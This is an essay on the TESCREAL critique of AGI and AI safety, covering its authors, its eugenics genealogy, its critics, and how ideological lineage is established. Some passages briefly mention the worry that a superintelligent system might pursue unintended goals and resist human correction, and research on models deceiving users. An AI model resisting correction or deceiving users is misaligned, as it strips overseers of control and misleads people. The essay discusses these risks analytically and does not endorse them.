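# The TESCREAL critique of AI safety and its selective treatment of ideological lineage

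## The critique, its authors and the movements it names

TESCREAL is an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced in 2023 for seven overlapping movements with a following in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as a single "TESCREAL bundle" and trace it to eugenics, the programme of improving the human stock by controlling heredity, which the English scientist Francis Galton founded in the nineteenth century. They argue that the bundle is a main reason companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks.

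Gebru and Torres place people with opposite aims for AGI in the same ideological family. Some want it built as soon as possible. Others work in AI safety, which studies how advanced AI could cause severe harm, including loss of human control, and how to prevent it. A number of people in that field want AGI delayed or never built.

### The authors

Gebru became known for her work in AI ethics, the field that studies harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, exploited labour and concentrated power. According to *Warnings Ignored*, by the blogger shewritesai, she spent nearly ten years in Apple's hardware division before earning a Stanford doctorate in computer vision in 2017. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*, which reported error rates of up to about 35% for darker-skinned women in tests of commercial face-analysis systems. At Google she led the Ethical AI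 team jointly with Margaret Mitchell and co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. She left the company in 2020 in a dispute over that paper. Gebru says Google fired her; Google said she had resigned.

Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to TIME, DAIR has studied the poorly paid workers on whom the technology industry depends, many of them in the Global South, and the ideological roots of people trying to build AGI. The TESCREAL work is part of the research on ideology. In 2026 Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award for her criticism of concentrated power in the AI sector, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*.

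Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, once belonged to the movements they now criticise. They grew up in an evangelical Christian family, left the faith, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", as they put it in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*. Torres told the writer R.U. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they at first disliked transhumanism, which they encountered in the mid-2000s, and that their second published paper attacked it.

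For about a decade afterwards Torres identified as a transhumanist, and later also as a longtermist and effective altruist. Torres's online CV shows how involved they were in these movements. In 2017 they published an introduction to existential risks, with a foreword by the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, and spent a few days as a visiting researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2018 they contributed a chapter to a volume on AI safety, arguing that priority should go to the "control problem" of keeping a superintelligent machine under human direction. As late as spring 2019 they were a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Torres, who now calls themself an "ardent apostate", had become a critic of longtermism by 2021, when the magazine *Aeon* published their essay *Against Longtermism*.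 They then took a doctorate in Hannover on the history of ideas about human extinction, followed by a postdoctoral post at Case Western Reserve University and an affiliation with the research organisation Data & Society.

### The seven ideologies

The letters in TESCREAL roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of Gebru and Torres's paper for general readers, supplies most of the names and dates below.

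Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Adherents and critics describe the aim differently. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to the critique, the rationalist writer Brennan describes technologies that would give people indefinitely long lives, new senses or a great mathematician's skill. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes re-engineering the species to create "a superior new race of 'posthumans'".

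Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Its adherents were libertarians who looked forward to technology and free markets increasing intelligence, order and vitality without limit. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the movement's Extropy Institute in 1988, and it closed in 2006. Torres concedes that Extropianism is mostly defunct but keeps the E in the acronym because it influenced later movements. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known person warning of extinction through AI, were both active Extropians in the 1990s.

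Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving AI will soon bring a "Singularity", a point at which technological change outruns human understanding, and that people should help to bring it about. An Extropian who went by Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted the Singularity for 2045. Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2000 that the Singularity was a good thing, now argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI.

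Cosmism, in the sense Gebru and Torres intend, comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* of 2010. Goertzel predicted that humans would merge with machines and "upload" their minds to computers, and that their descendants would spread through the universe and re-engineer it.

Rationalism with a capital R is the outlook of a community that formed around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It has little to do with the philosophical doctrine of the same name. Members of the community try to reason better by learning probability theory and spotting their own biases. Many of them concluded early that AI was among the most important problems in the world.

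Effective Altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and explicit calculation to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. It became organised in Oxford in 2011, when the Centre for Effective Altruism formed around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The movement's first cause was global poverty. One of its better-known ideas is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the income.

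Longtermism emerged from EA in Oxford during the 2010s. MacAskill defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A stronger version, which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill set out in 2019, allows someone evaluating an action to set aside its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. The reasoning multiplies the number of possible future lives by their probability. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. For anyone who accepts that figure and this method, raising the chance of such a future by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> is worth 10<sup>18</sup> lives, far more than the number of people now alive.

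A person can hold one of these views without the others, so it matters whom the label covers. The Truthdig article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later, much more broadly, as anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies. Torres's examples are Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Elon Musk, the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor to EA causes. Globaia cautions that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies, and that the paper's claim is about the worldviews behind the race to AGI.

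### AGI, safety, ethics and acceleration

People trying to build AGI disagree about what it is. OpenAI's charter defines it economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss requires a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person in real time. The term came into wider use through a 2007 book that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had suggested the term.

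An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if it killed nobody. Torres describes the term more pointedly, as any event that would prevent a posthuman utopia full of happy digital people. Existential risk from AI is a central concern of AI safety, but the field also covers lesser catastrophes and everyday technical work on making models do what their developers intend.

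The border between AI safety and AI ethics is blurred, so researchers who want to count papers have to define it themselves. In *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, Silva (2026) classifies research as safety if it is about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, is classified as ethics. The two fields share some concerns, including human oversight and the opacity of models. "AI safety" can also mean a community with its own funders, vocabulary and meeting places, and a claim about that community's ideological origins may not hold for everyone who studies the subject.

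Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI developed as fast as possible with little or no regulation. Its name is meant to mock Effective Altruism. Its adherents, among them the physicist Guillaume Verdon, regard delay as the real existential threat and call their opponents "doomers". The movement has no letter in the acronym, but Torres counts it as part of the bundle. DAIR's introduction to the critique, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes Torres's verdict that the effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

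### Publication and present use

The acronym circulated for about a year before the paper behind it appeared. Gebru presented the joint work at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in 2023, in a talk entitled *Eugenics and the promise of utopia through AGI*. By September, scholars in other fields had cited the talk, as in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023). Torres explained the acronym in a Twitter thread in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and Gebru and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors replied with a statement.

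Torres's long article for Truthdig followed in June 2023, as the second part of a series on eugenics in the twenty-first century. By then the *Financial Times* and *Business Insider* had used the term, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". Gebru and Torres also explained the idea together at a live Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. *The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024, is the fullest statement of the argument.

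Torres has since written an entry, *TESCREAL*, for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Society*. Torres's CV lists it under 2025 as forthcoming, and Religion News Service still called it forthcoming in May 2026. In the summary, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces its roots to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as eugenics. Torres presents the framework as a way to criticise the AGI race through its causes, whereas other critics start from consequences such as energy use, exploited workers and disinformation.

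Journalists and scholars were still using the critique in 2026. In April of that year someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had called himself an "AI safetyist" in a podcast interview, and leading accelerationists and safety advocates partly blamed each other. Religion News Service asked Torres about the quarrel, and Torres described it as a family dispute within a "secular religion". The same report included objections from Brennan and from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who called the framework "highly polemical". In November Silva and Oduro applied the critique in an academic study of anti-Blackness. They used language models to help classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers over that period.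 Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro attribute this omission to the safety community's intellectual roots in eugenics, an explanation they take from Gebru and Torres rather than from the counts.

### Three separate questions

That use of the critique links a history to a judgement about a field. Connecting the two involves three questions, and someone can answer any one of them without answering the others.

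Gebru and Torres make claims about lineage, meaning the ideas, people, institutions and money that a position came from. Historians can check these claims against mailing lists, grant records, citations and the memories of those involved, and may find that only some are accurate.

Another question is whether critics apply their scrutiny evenly, since accelerationism, the commercial AI industry, the mathematics of machine learning and AI ethics also have ancestors. Scrutiny is selective when a critic applies a test to one position but not to a relevantly similar one, without a reason that justifies the difference. Selectivity is separate from accuracy, because an accurate history of AI safety could still be selective.

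People in AI safety argue, for instance, that a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals they did not intend and resist correction. A reader who accepted every link from Galton to a present-day safety institute, and saw the same tracing applied to everyone else, would still have to work out whether this history makes that claim less likely to be true.

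## What Gebru and Torres argue, premise by premise

Gebru and Torres aim their *First Monday* paper at the race to build AGI. They ask why people in AI so often treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and answer that the values behind it come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they add that the old eugenicists' racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism persist as a result. Five premises carry the historical part of the case:

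1. The seven ideologies descend from eugenics, by way of transhumanism.
2. The same people, organisations and donors recur across the seven.
3. The seven share a vision of the future in which advanced technology brings either paradise or extinction.
4. People who hold these views founded, funded or lead the companies trying to build AGI.
5. The prejudices of the early eugenicists survive in the communities around these ideologies.

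Gebru and Torres cite descent, overlap and a common vision as reasons for treating seven movements as one. They connect this bundle to AGI through the movements' influence on AI companies, which Torres calls perhaps the bundle's most important feature. Their claim about prejudice gives a reason to object to the bundle. They also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined purpose, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is doing now. Neither of these two arguments depends on a link to Galton.

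### Where AI safety comes in

None of the five premises mentions AI safety. Someone could accept all of them and still see safety research as a sensible response to a race that other people started.

Torres makes the most direct connection in the 2023 Truthdig article, writing that longtermists "pioneered the field of 'AI safety'" because a safe AGI would make it much more likely that enormous numbers of future people come to exist. On this account, the field is part of the project, and its purpose is to get humanity safely to the posthuman future.

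Gebru reaches this conclusion from the history of the AI companies. At the live Truthdig event, she described a cycle that repeats every few years, in which fear of someone else's AGI leads to another company building its own. In her account, DeepMind set out to build AGI and bring about utopia, with money from Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others became afraid and founded OpenAI to save humanity from the wrong sort of AGI. Some of OpenAI's staff then thought it was not committed enough to Effective Altruism and left to found Anthropic. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and later announced xAI. (Gebru put the gap at a day; Globaia puts it at three months.)

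Gebru and Torres's abstract mostly attributes the word "safety" to the builders of AGI. They put "safe AGI" in quotation marks and accuse the movement of using the language of safety to evade accountability. According to Globaia, talk of safety first draws resources to AGI and then turns scrutiny towards a hypothetical apocalypse.

An accusation about how a company presents itself does not apply to a doctoral student who studies how models deceive their users, or to a campaigner who wants AGI banned. Some readers, including Silva, have nonetheless read the critique as a judgment on the whole field. Torres's article supports that reading somewhat, and the abstract supports it much less. How well the history fits the field is a separate question.

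### Descent from eugenics, in two waves

Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit their natural abilities, and that well-chosen marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Positive eugenics meant encouraging the supposedly fit to have more children, and negative eugenics meant preventing the supposedly unfit from reproducing. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template, according to Globaia.

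Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. The second differs mainly in method, as Torres explained at the Truthdig event. First-wave eugenicists tried to change the frequency of traits such as intelligence in a population by influencing who had children, which takes many generations. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to alter people directly. By the 1980s enthusiasts were also discussing nanotechnology, and they added AI to the list. The second wave would also leave the choice to individuals or parents, whereas states had often imposed the first, so some writers call the second wave "liberal eugenics".

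Transhumanism spans both waves. Torres says that first-wave eugenicists developed it by asking why, if selective breeding could produce the best possible human, anyone should stop there. Torres's main example is Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that by controlling heredity the human species could "transcend itself", and who became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. An article from the University of Fribourg confirms that he was president from 1959 to 1962 and describes him as an unwavering promoter of eugenics even after the Second World War. Torres says that modern transhumanists combined Huxley's aim with second-wave methods in the late 1980s.

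Gebru and Torres then connect this lineage to AGI through Goertzel, who popularised the term. He was a transhumanist and cosmist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, and his stated aim was "transhuman AGI". Gebru said she had long noticed eugenic undertones in AI research but had not expected such a direct link.

Gebru and Torres also see a resemblance between the utopianism of the TESCREAL ideologies and that of eugenics. Galton wrote a novel about a place where people had to pass psychometric tests before they could have children, and H. G. Wells also presented eugenics as a way to create a better world. Gebru said at the event that twentieth-century eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible.

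A transhumanist can accept that transhumanism descends from first-wave eugenics and still dispute which of its features were inherited. Most people now abhor the first wave for its coercion and its ranking of races. Someone who wants a longer life or a better memory, and wants others to be free to refuse, has rejected the coercion and need not accept the racial ranking. Because the word "eugenics" covers both programmes, they can look more alike than they are.

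Torres replies that a liberal programme would be illiberal in practice. They did not explain why at the event, but the usual argument is that once some parents enhance their children, others must do the same or let theirs fall behind. Defenders of the critique also point out that the interest in heredity did not end with Huxley. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses selecting embryos for intelligence as one way to produce smarter people. That is fair evidence that second-wave ideas persist in the bundle, but it does not help resolve the moral dispute over voluntary enhancement.

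The line of descent is also weaker towards the end of the acronym. Huxley named transhumanism, and Extropians organised it. Torres describes Effective Altruism as what happens when Rationalists turn from reasoning to morality, but its founders were Oxford moral philosophers who began by focusing on global poverty.

### The same people in several movements

The acronym began as shorthand. Torres said at the Truthdig event that the two kept having to stop and list each person's affiliations while writing the paper. Bostrom's list was the longest. He was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, had Goertzel as a close colleague and helped to found longtermism. His Future of Humanity Institute also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

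The movements also share donors. Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, according to Globaia. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds much of Effective Altruism through the foundation Open Philanthropy and is also among the top contributors to Yudkowsky's institute. Torres compares the movements to suburban sprawl, in which separate towns grow until nobody can find the borders between them.

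Part of this overlap is built into Torres's broader definition of a TESCREAList, which requires links to more than one of the ideologies. The substantive claim is that people in one movement tend to be in the others, and testing it would require membership figures or surveys. A list of famous individuals shows that the leaderships overlap, but it is little evidence about ordinary members, such as someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets.

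Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist and long-standing transhumanist on the political left, went further in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They argue that critics of the bundle imagine a cabal of Silicon Valley elites promoting a toxic, reactionary package, and that this style of analysis has a long and misleading history. They add that the label excuses lazy scholarship by reducing a complicated set of ideas to a single thing. They would prefer a left-wing futurism that corrects the faults of these philosophies.

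One respondent concedes that including cosmism is a stretch but rejects the rest of the criticism, arguing that the other labels all fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky and that grouping people loosely under an unflattering name does not amount to alleging a plot. The respondent seems right that this is not literally a conspiracy theory, which needs hidden coordination, since Gebru and Torres rely on published manifestos, grants and an archived mailing list. But Torres's rhetoric invites the comparison. The Truthdig article ends by warning that these ideologies have "infiltrated the highest echelons of power", which implies secrecy, although the people it describes publish books about what they want. The complaint that the term treats a collection of ideas as a single thing is harder to answer. Once the bundle has a name, it is easy to write that it wants or funds something when only some of the people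 in it do.

### A shared vision of the future

Torres argued at the Truthdig event that the people who most want AGI and the people who most fear it differ mainly over how likely it is to kill everyone. Accelerationists think the chance is low, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky think it is high. Both, in Torres's account, imagine people becoming digital, living indefinitely and spreading through space. Gebru calls utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin. Either one makes AGI the most important thing in the world and gives a small group of people a reason to think that they in particular must handle it.

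Gebru also sees a tendency to maximise some quantity in all seven ideologies. Torres was more careful, saying that a transhumanist or even a longtermist need not be a utilitarian, though many are. Torres cites the early work of Bostrom, who first defined existential risk in terms of transhumanism and a year later widened the definition to include explicitly utilitarian considerations.

Silva extends the point about apocalypse, saying that fear of it has driven members of the bundle to try to develop AGI first. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, Silva also argues that the idea of "humanity" in these visions leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

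Brennan thinks Torres has confused people's beliefs with the premises of their conversations. Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue only because they agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both favour elections and equal laws, and "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what they share. Brennan grants that "TESCREALism" can help outsiders in the same way, but the name becomes misleading when Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting them all. An effective altruist, for example, may believe that advanced AI is dangerous and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

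Gebru and Torres have a partial answer, because their claim concerns the worldview that drives the race. Globaia notes in their defence that not everyone associated with an ideology believes all of it. Brennan's own list also supports their case more than it seems to, because it includes a value, that minds descended from ours *should* spread across the stars. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen both hold that value, they share a goal as well as a subject of debate.

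Brennan's argument is much stronger than Torres's when it concerns people who share only the worry about extinction. People can fear human extinction without imagining a future paradise, since eight billion deaths are bad enough. Torres says that longtermists would see the loss of trillions of future people as the greater tragedy, and some do. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect the danger well before 2100 and do not justify their work by a one-in-a-billion chance of saving digital descendants. If they are right about the timing, they have reason to worry whatever they think about the far future.

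Lazar has also objected that the framework leaves out strands of thought. Torres has never treated the list as closed. When Gebru suggested in 2023 that effective accelerationism might need a letter, Torres agreed that the acronym might have to get "even clunkier". But adding letters only partly answers the objection. If other traditions also shaped the people building AI, a longer acronym would still leave it unclear how much the bundle itself contributed.

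### Influence on the companies building AGI

Most of the evidence here concerns money and founders. The figures below come from Globaia's digest of the paper.

| Organisation | Backing from people Gebru and Torres associate with the bundle |
|---|---|
| DeepMind | Early investment from Thiel, Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn |
| OpenAI | $1 billion in pledges at its founding in 2015, from Musk, Thiel, Altman and others; $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 |
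| Anthropic | Most of the $704 million it raised in its first year, including $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies |

DeepMind's founders approached Thiel at his mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Musk and Thiel both took ideas from *Superintelligence*. In that book, Bostrom calls doom the "default outcome" of a misaligned AGI but still wants an aligned AGI built.

Not every item is as well supported. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI. A grant to an adviser's nonprofit is not an investment in the company, so this item shows a personal connection to xAI rather than funding for it.

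The obvious rival explanation is profit. In the Truthdig article Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive" but calls the ideology an equally integral part of the picture. The timing supports Torres up to a point, since the ideology may well explain who started the race to build AGI but does less to explain why the race has grown so large. In 2010 nobody had a product to sell, and a person had to believe something unusual to put money into AGI. By 2023 Microsoft was reportedly investing $10 billion in OpenAI, ten times what the founders had pledged. A machine that met the economic definition in OpenAI's charter would appeal even to investors who know nothing about transhumanism.

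Gebru also concedes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning (the technique behind present AI systems), were not part of the bundle. She described a merger in which companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI brought deep-learning researchers together with believers in AGI. She regrets that Bengio went into "full-blown Doomer mode" after talking to Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and takes this as a sign that she is dealing with a secular religion. Her account leaves open whether Bengio had adopted an ideology or been convinced by an argument.

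### Inherited prejudice

Gebru and Torres support this premise mainly with the writings of prominent people. Torres found an email Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s that used a racial slur and asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, but Torres objects that he apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about intelligence. According to Globaia, leading figures ranked races by intelligence in other messages from 1996, while members worried that the press would call them racists and neo-Nazis. At the Truthdig event, Torres added that several leading longtermists had cited Charles Murray with approval. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a much-criticised 1994 book on intelligence that discusses differences between racial groups.

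Further evidence comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children until the species can no longer sustain an advanced civilisation. First-wave eugenicists commonly feared this. Bostrom did not rate the danger highly, however. He noted that IQ scores had been rising, and thought genetic change was too slow to matter before other developments overtook it.

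In one institutional example, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", according to Carla Cremer, a former member of the movement. Someone with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 would earn them. People who worked on AI scored highest, and those who worked on poverty or climate change scored low.

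Together these show that some influential people in the bundle have held views that Galton would have recognised. For the premise to hold, such views must also be widespread, and the movements must have inherited them. Torres told the event that once you start looking for discriminatory attitudes in these communities, they "pop up everywhere". Such a search finds examples in any large population, so it cannot show that such attitudes are more common here than among, say, economists or surgeons. Brennan makes a similar point about Bankman-Fried's fraud, arguing that every sufficiently large movement contains people who do evil things.

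Inheritance is even harder to establish. People could get a belief in racial differences in intelligence from reading *The Bell Curve*, without any influence from Huxley. Torres also cites Peter Singer, whose philosophical work inspired much of Effective Altruism, for a 1980s book that defended infanticide for some disabled babies. Disabled people have good reason to find the book alarming, but Singer argued from a utilitarian view about which beings have a claim to life, not from a theory of heredity.

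Torres accepts that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, but answers the complaint about numbers by saying that the most influential figures often champion them. This is a good reply when those figures direct institutions and money, as Bostrom did. The premise remains unproven for ordinary members and for AI researchers who have never heard of the seven ideologies.

### Testing a system that has no defined purpose

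The argument about testing is an engineering argument and does not depend on this history. Someone who builds a program to detect a disease in cassava leaves can say what the program is for, where farmers will use it and what counts as a mistake. The tester then knows what population of cases to sample from. If the program makes no errors on 3,000 representative photographs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about one in a thousand.

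That calculation works only if the test cases are representative. By most definitions, AGI is supposed to handle any task in any setting, so there is no population of cases to represent, and a run of successes covers only the tasks somebody thought to try. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can test an undefined system for safety the way engineers test other things. They ask researchers to build tools with a stated job instead, such as translating a particular language.

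Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 and advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. Globaia recounts that the public demonstration ended after three days, once users had got the model to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. The episode is a fair example of a company promising too much, but it is mixed evidence about testability. Members of the public tested Galactica and found its faults almost at once, though they could not have shown that a better-behaved model had none.

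A defender of general systems can say that testers can start from a specific danger instead of a purpose. Whether a model will help a stranger write malicious software is a well-defined question, whatever else the model can do. Testers can work through a list of such dangers, and a developer can limit where people use the system. Gebru and Torres can reply that a list covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and that a system that can do almost anything has unusually many ways to go wrong. They can also reply that limiting a system's use means giving it a defined purpose, which is what they asked for. On balance, their argument shows that passing tests cannot certify a fully general system as safe, though the tests still have some value.

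Many of the people the critique is about should welcome this conclusion. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely. His reasons differ from Gebru's, but they agree that nobody should now build an AGI. Brennan adds that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Other critics of AGI don't use the genealogy. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to state and justify their goals. It recommends setting specific engineering and societal goals, allowing several approaches at once, and including more disciplines and communities. A reader can accept all of this and still think the eugenics history is wrong or irrelevant.

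### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru and Torres write at length about harms that are already happening. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion images that developers used to train image generators. The largest models also use a lot of energy. Gebru argued at the Truthdig event that much of this is ordinary corporate conduct, which existing agencies could regulate. They could, for example, make companies disclose their training data and obtain consent for it.

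Gebru complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from these subjects. In her retelling, Hinton said on CNN that her concerns about language models were minuscule next to his. Globaia quotes Tegmark's answer to a question about present harms such as biometric surveillance: "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter." Torres traces the attitude to longtermism, and to Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". But Tegmark had just said that extinction was not in the very distant future. Anyone who believed that prediction about timing would have grounds to rank the dangers as he did, whether or not they were a longtermist.

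In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate harms to society or its benefits. Participants then reported how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. In general, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

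These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, so that headlines about extinction leave less for discrimination. They do not test Gebru and Torres's main concern, which is how companies, funders and legislators spend their time and money. A minister has limited time for AI, and a foundation cannot give the same money to two causes. Gebru and Torres support this concern mostly with examples rather than measurements. One example is Lesan AI, a start-up that makes translation software for Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer reported that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large models perform poorly in those languages. The company lost that money because of exaggerated claims about what general models can do, not because of fear of extinction. To show that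 extinction talk has displaced other work, someone would have to track grants and legislative time over several years and find that attention to present harms fell as attention to extinction rose.

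## How an ideological lineage is established, and how far AI safety fits

The claim that one position descends from another is a causal claim. It means that something passed from the earlier people to the later ones, who would probably think or act differently without it. Arguments about the TESCREAL bundle use five kinds of link as evidence, and these differ considerably in what they can prove.

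| Link | What establishes it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited ideas | A later author cites the earlier one, or demonstrably read them, and uses the same idea | That the later author accepted the rest of the earlier doctrine, or had no other source |
| Shared people | Membership records, letters, archived messages | That a person carried the beliefs of one group into the next, or that their colleagues hold those beliefs |
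| Founding institutions | Charters, founders' statements, records of who started an organisation and why | What the staff believe twenty years later |
| Money | Dated grants and investments | That the donor changed anyone's mind, since donors also pay people who already agree with them |
| Mere resemblance | A comparison of two texts or movements | Any descent at all |

Resemblance is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to find. Popular histories of transhumanism often begin with Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who sought immortality. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, warns that looking for transhumanist ideas in Francis Bacon or Immanuel Kant risks finding similarities that come from a modern reading of their words. Some of the evidence about the TESCREAL bundle is also resemblance, such as Gebru's remark that eugenicists, too, wanted to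 do the most good possible, and Torres's comparison, in Religion News Service, of the singularity with the Rapture. A resemblance is a good reason to look for evidence of influence, such as a letter or a reading list. Until someone finds it, the two groups may have reached the same idea independently.

When funding is used as evidence of lineage, the dates matter most. A grant made after a researcher published a view cannot have caused that view, though it may explain why far more people are paid to defend it than to defend a rival view.

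A counterfactual test of whether the position would exist without the supposed ancestor helps show how much any of these links mattered. The best evidence is an independent case, in which someone who had no contact with the ancestor reached the same position. An ancestor can be real but unnecessary. For example, a student who learned calculus from a pupil of Leibniz owed it to Leibniz, even though Newton's followers would have taught it without him.

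The answer also depends on whether "AI safety" means the idea that clever machines might escape human control or the field with its own institutes, conferences and donors. The two have rather different histories.

### What ties AI safety to the bundle

The people are easy to trace because an archive of the Extropian mailing list survives. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* reports that Torres found in it a racist email Bostrom sent in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics. The archive shows that Bostrom took part in the list, but evidence of what he carried from it into his work on AI has to come from his later writing.

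The inheritance of ideas is clear in Yudkowsky's case. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, recounts that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build advanced AI safely, because he expected such AI to do enormous good. In his "default scenario", the first self-modifying "transhuman AI" would potentially have nearly absolute physical power over the world. He therefore wanted to make it "Friendly", or benevolent towards people. He later proposed that such a machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

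Both the hope and the vocabulary belong to 1990s transhumanism. At some point the institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers, though Burden cannot say exactly when. Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. His change of mind does not remove the link to transhumanism, since people inherit problems as well as answers, but it limits what anyone can infer about his present views from his early ones.

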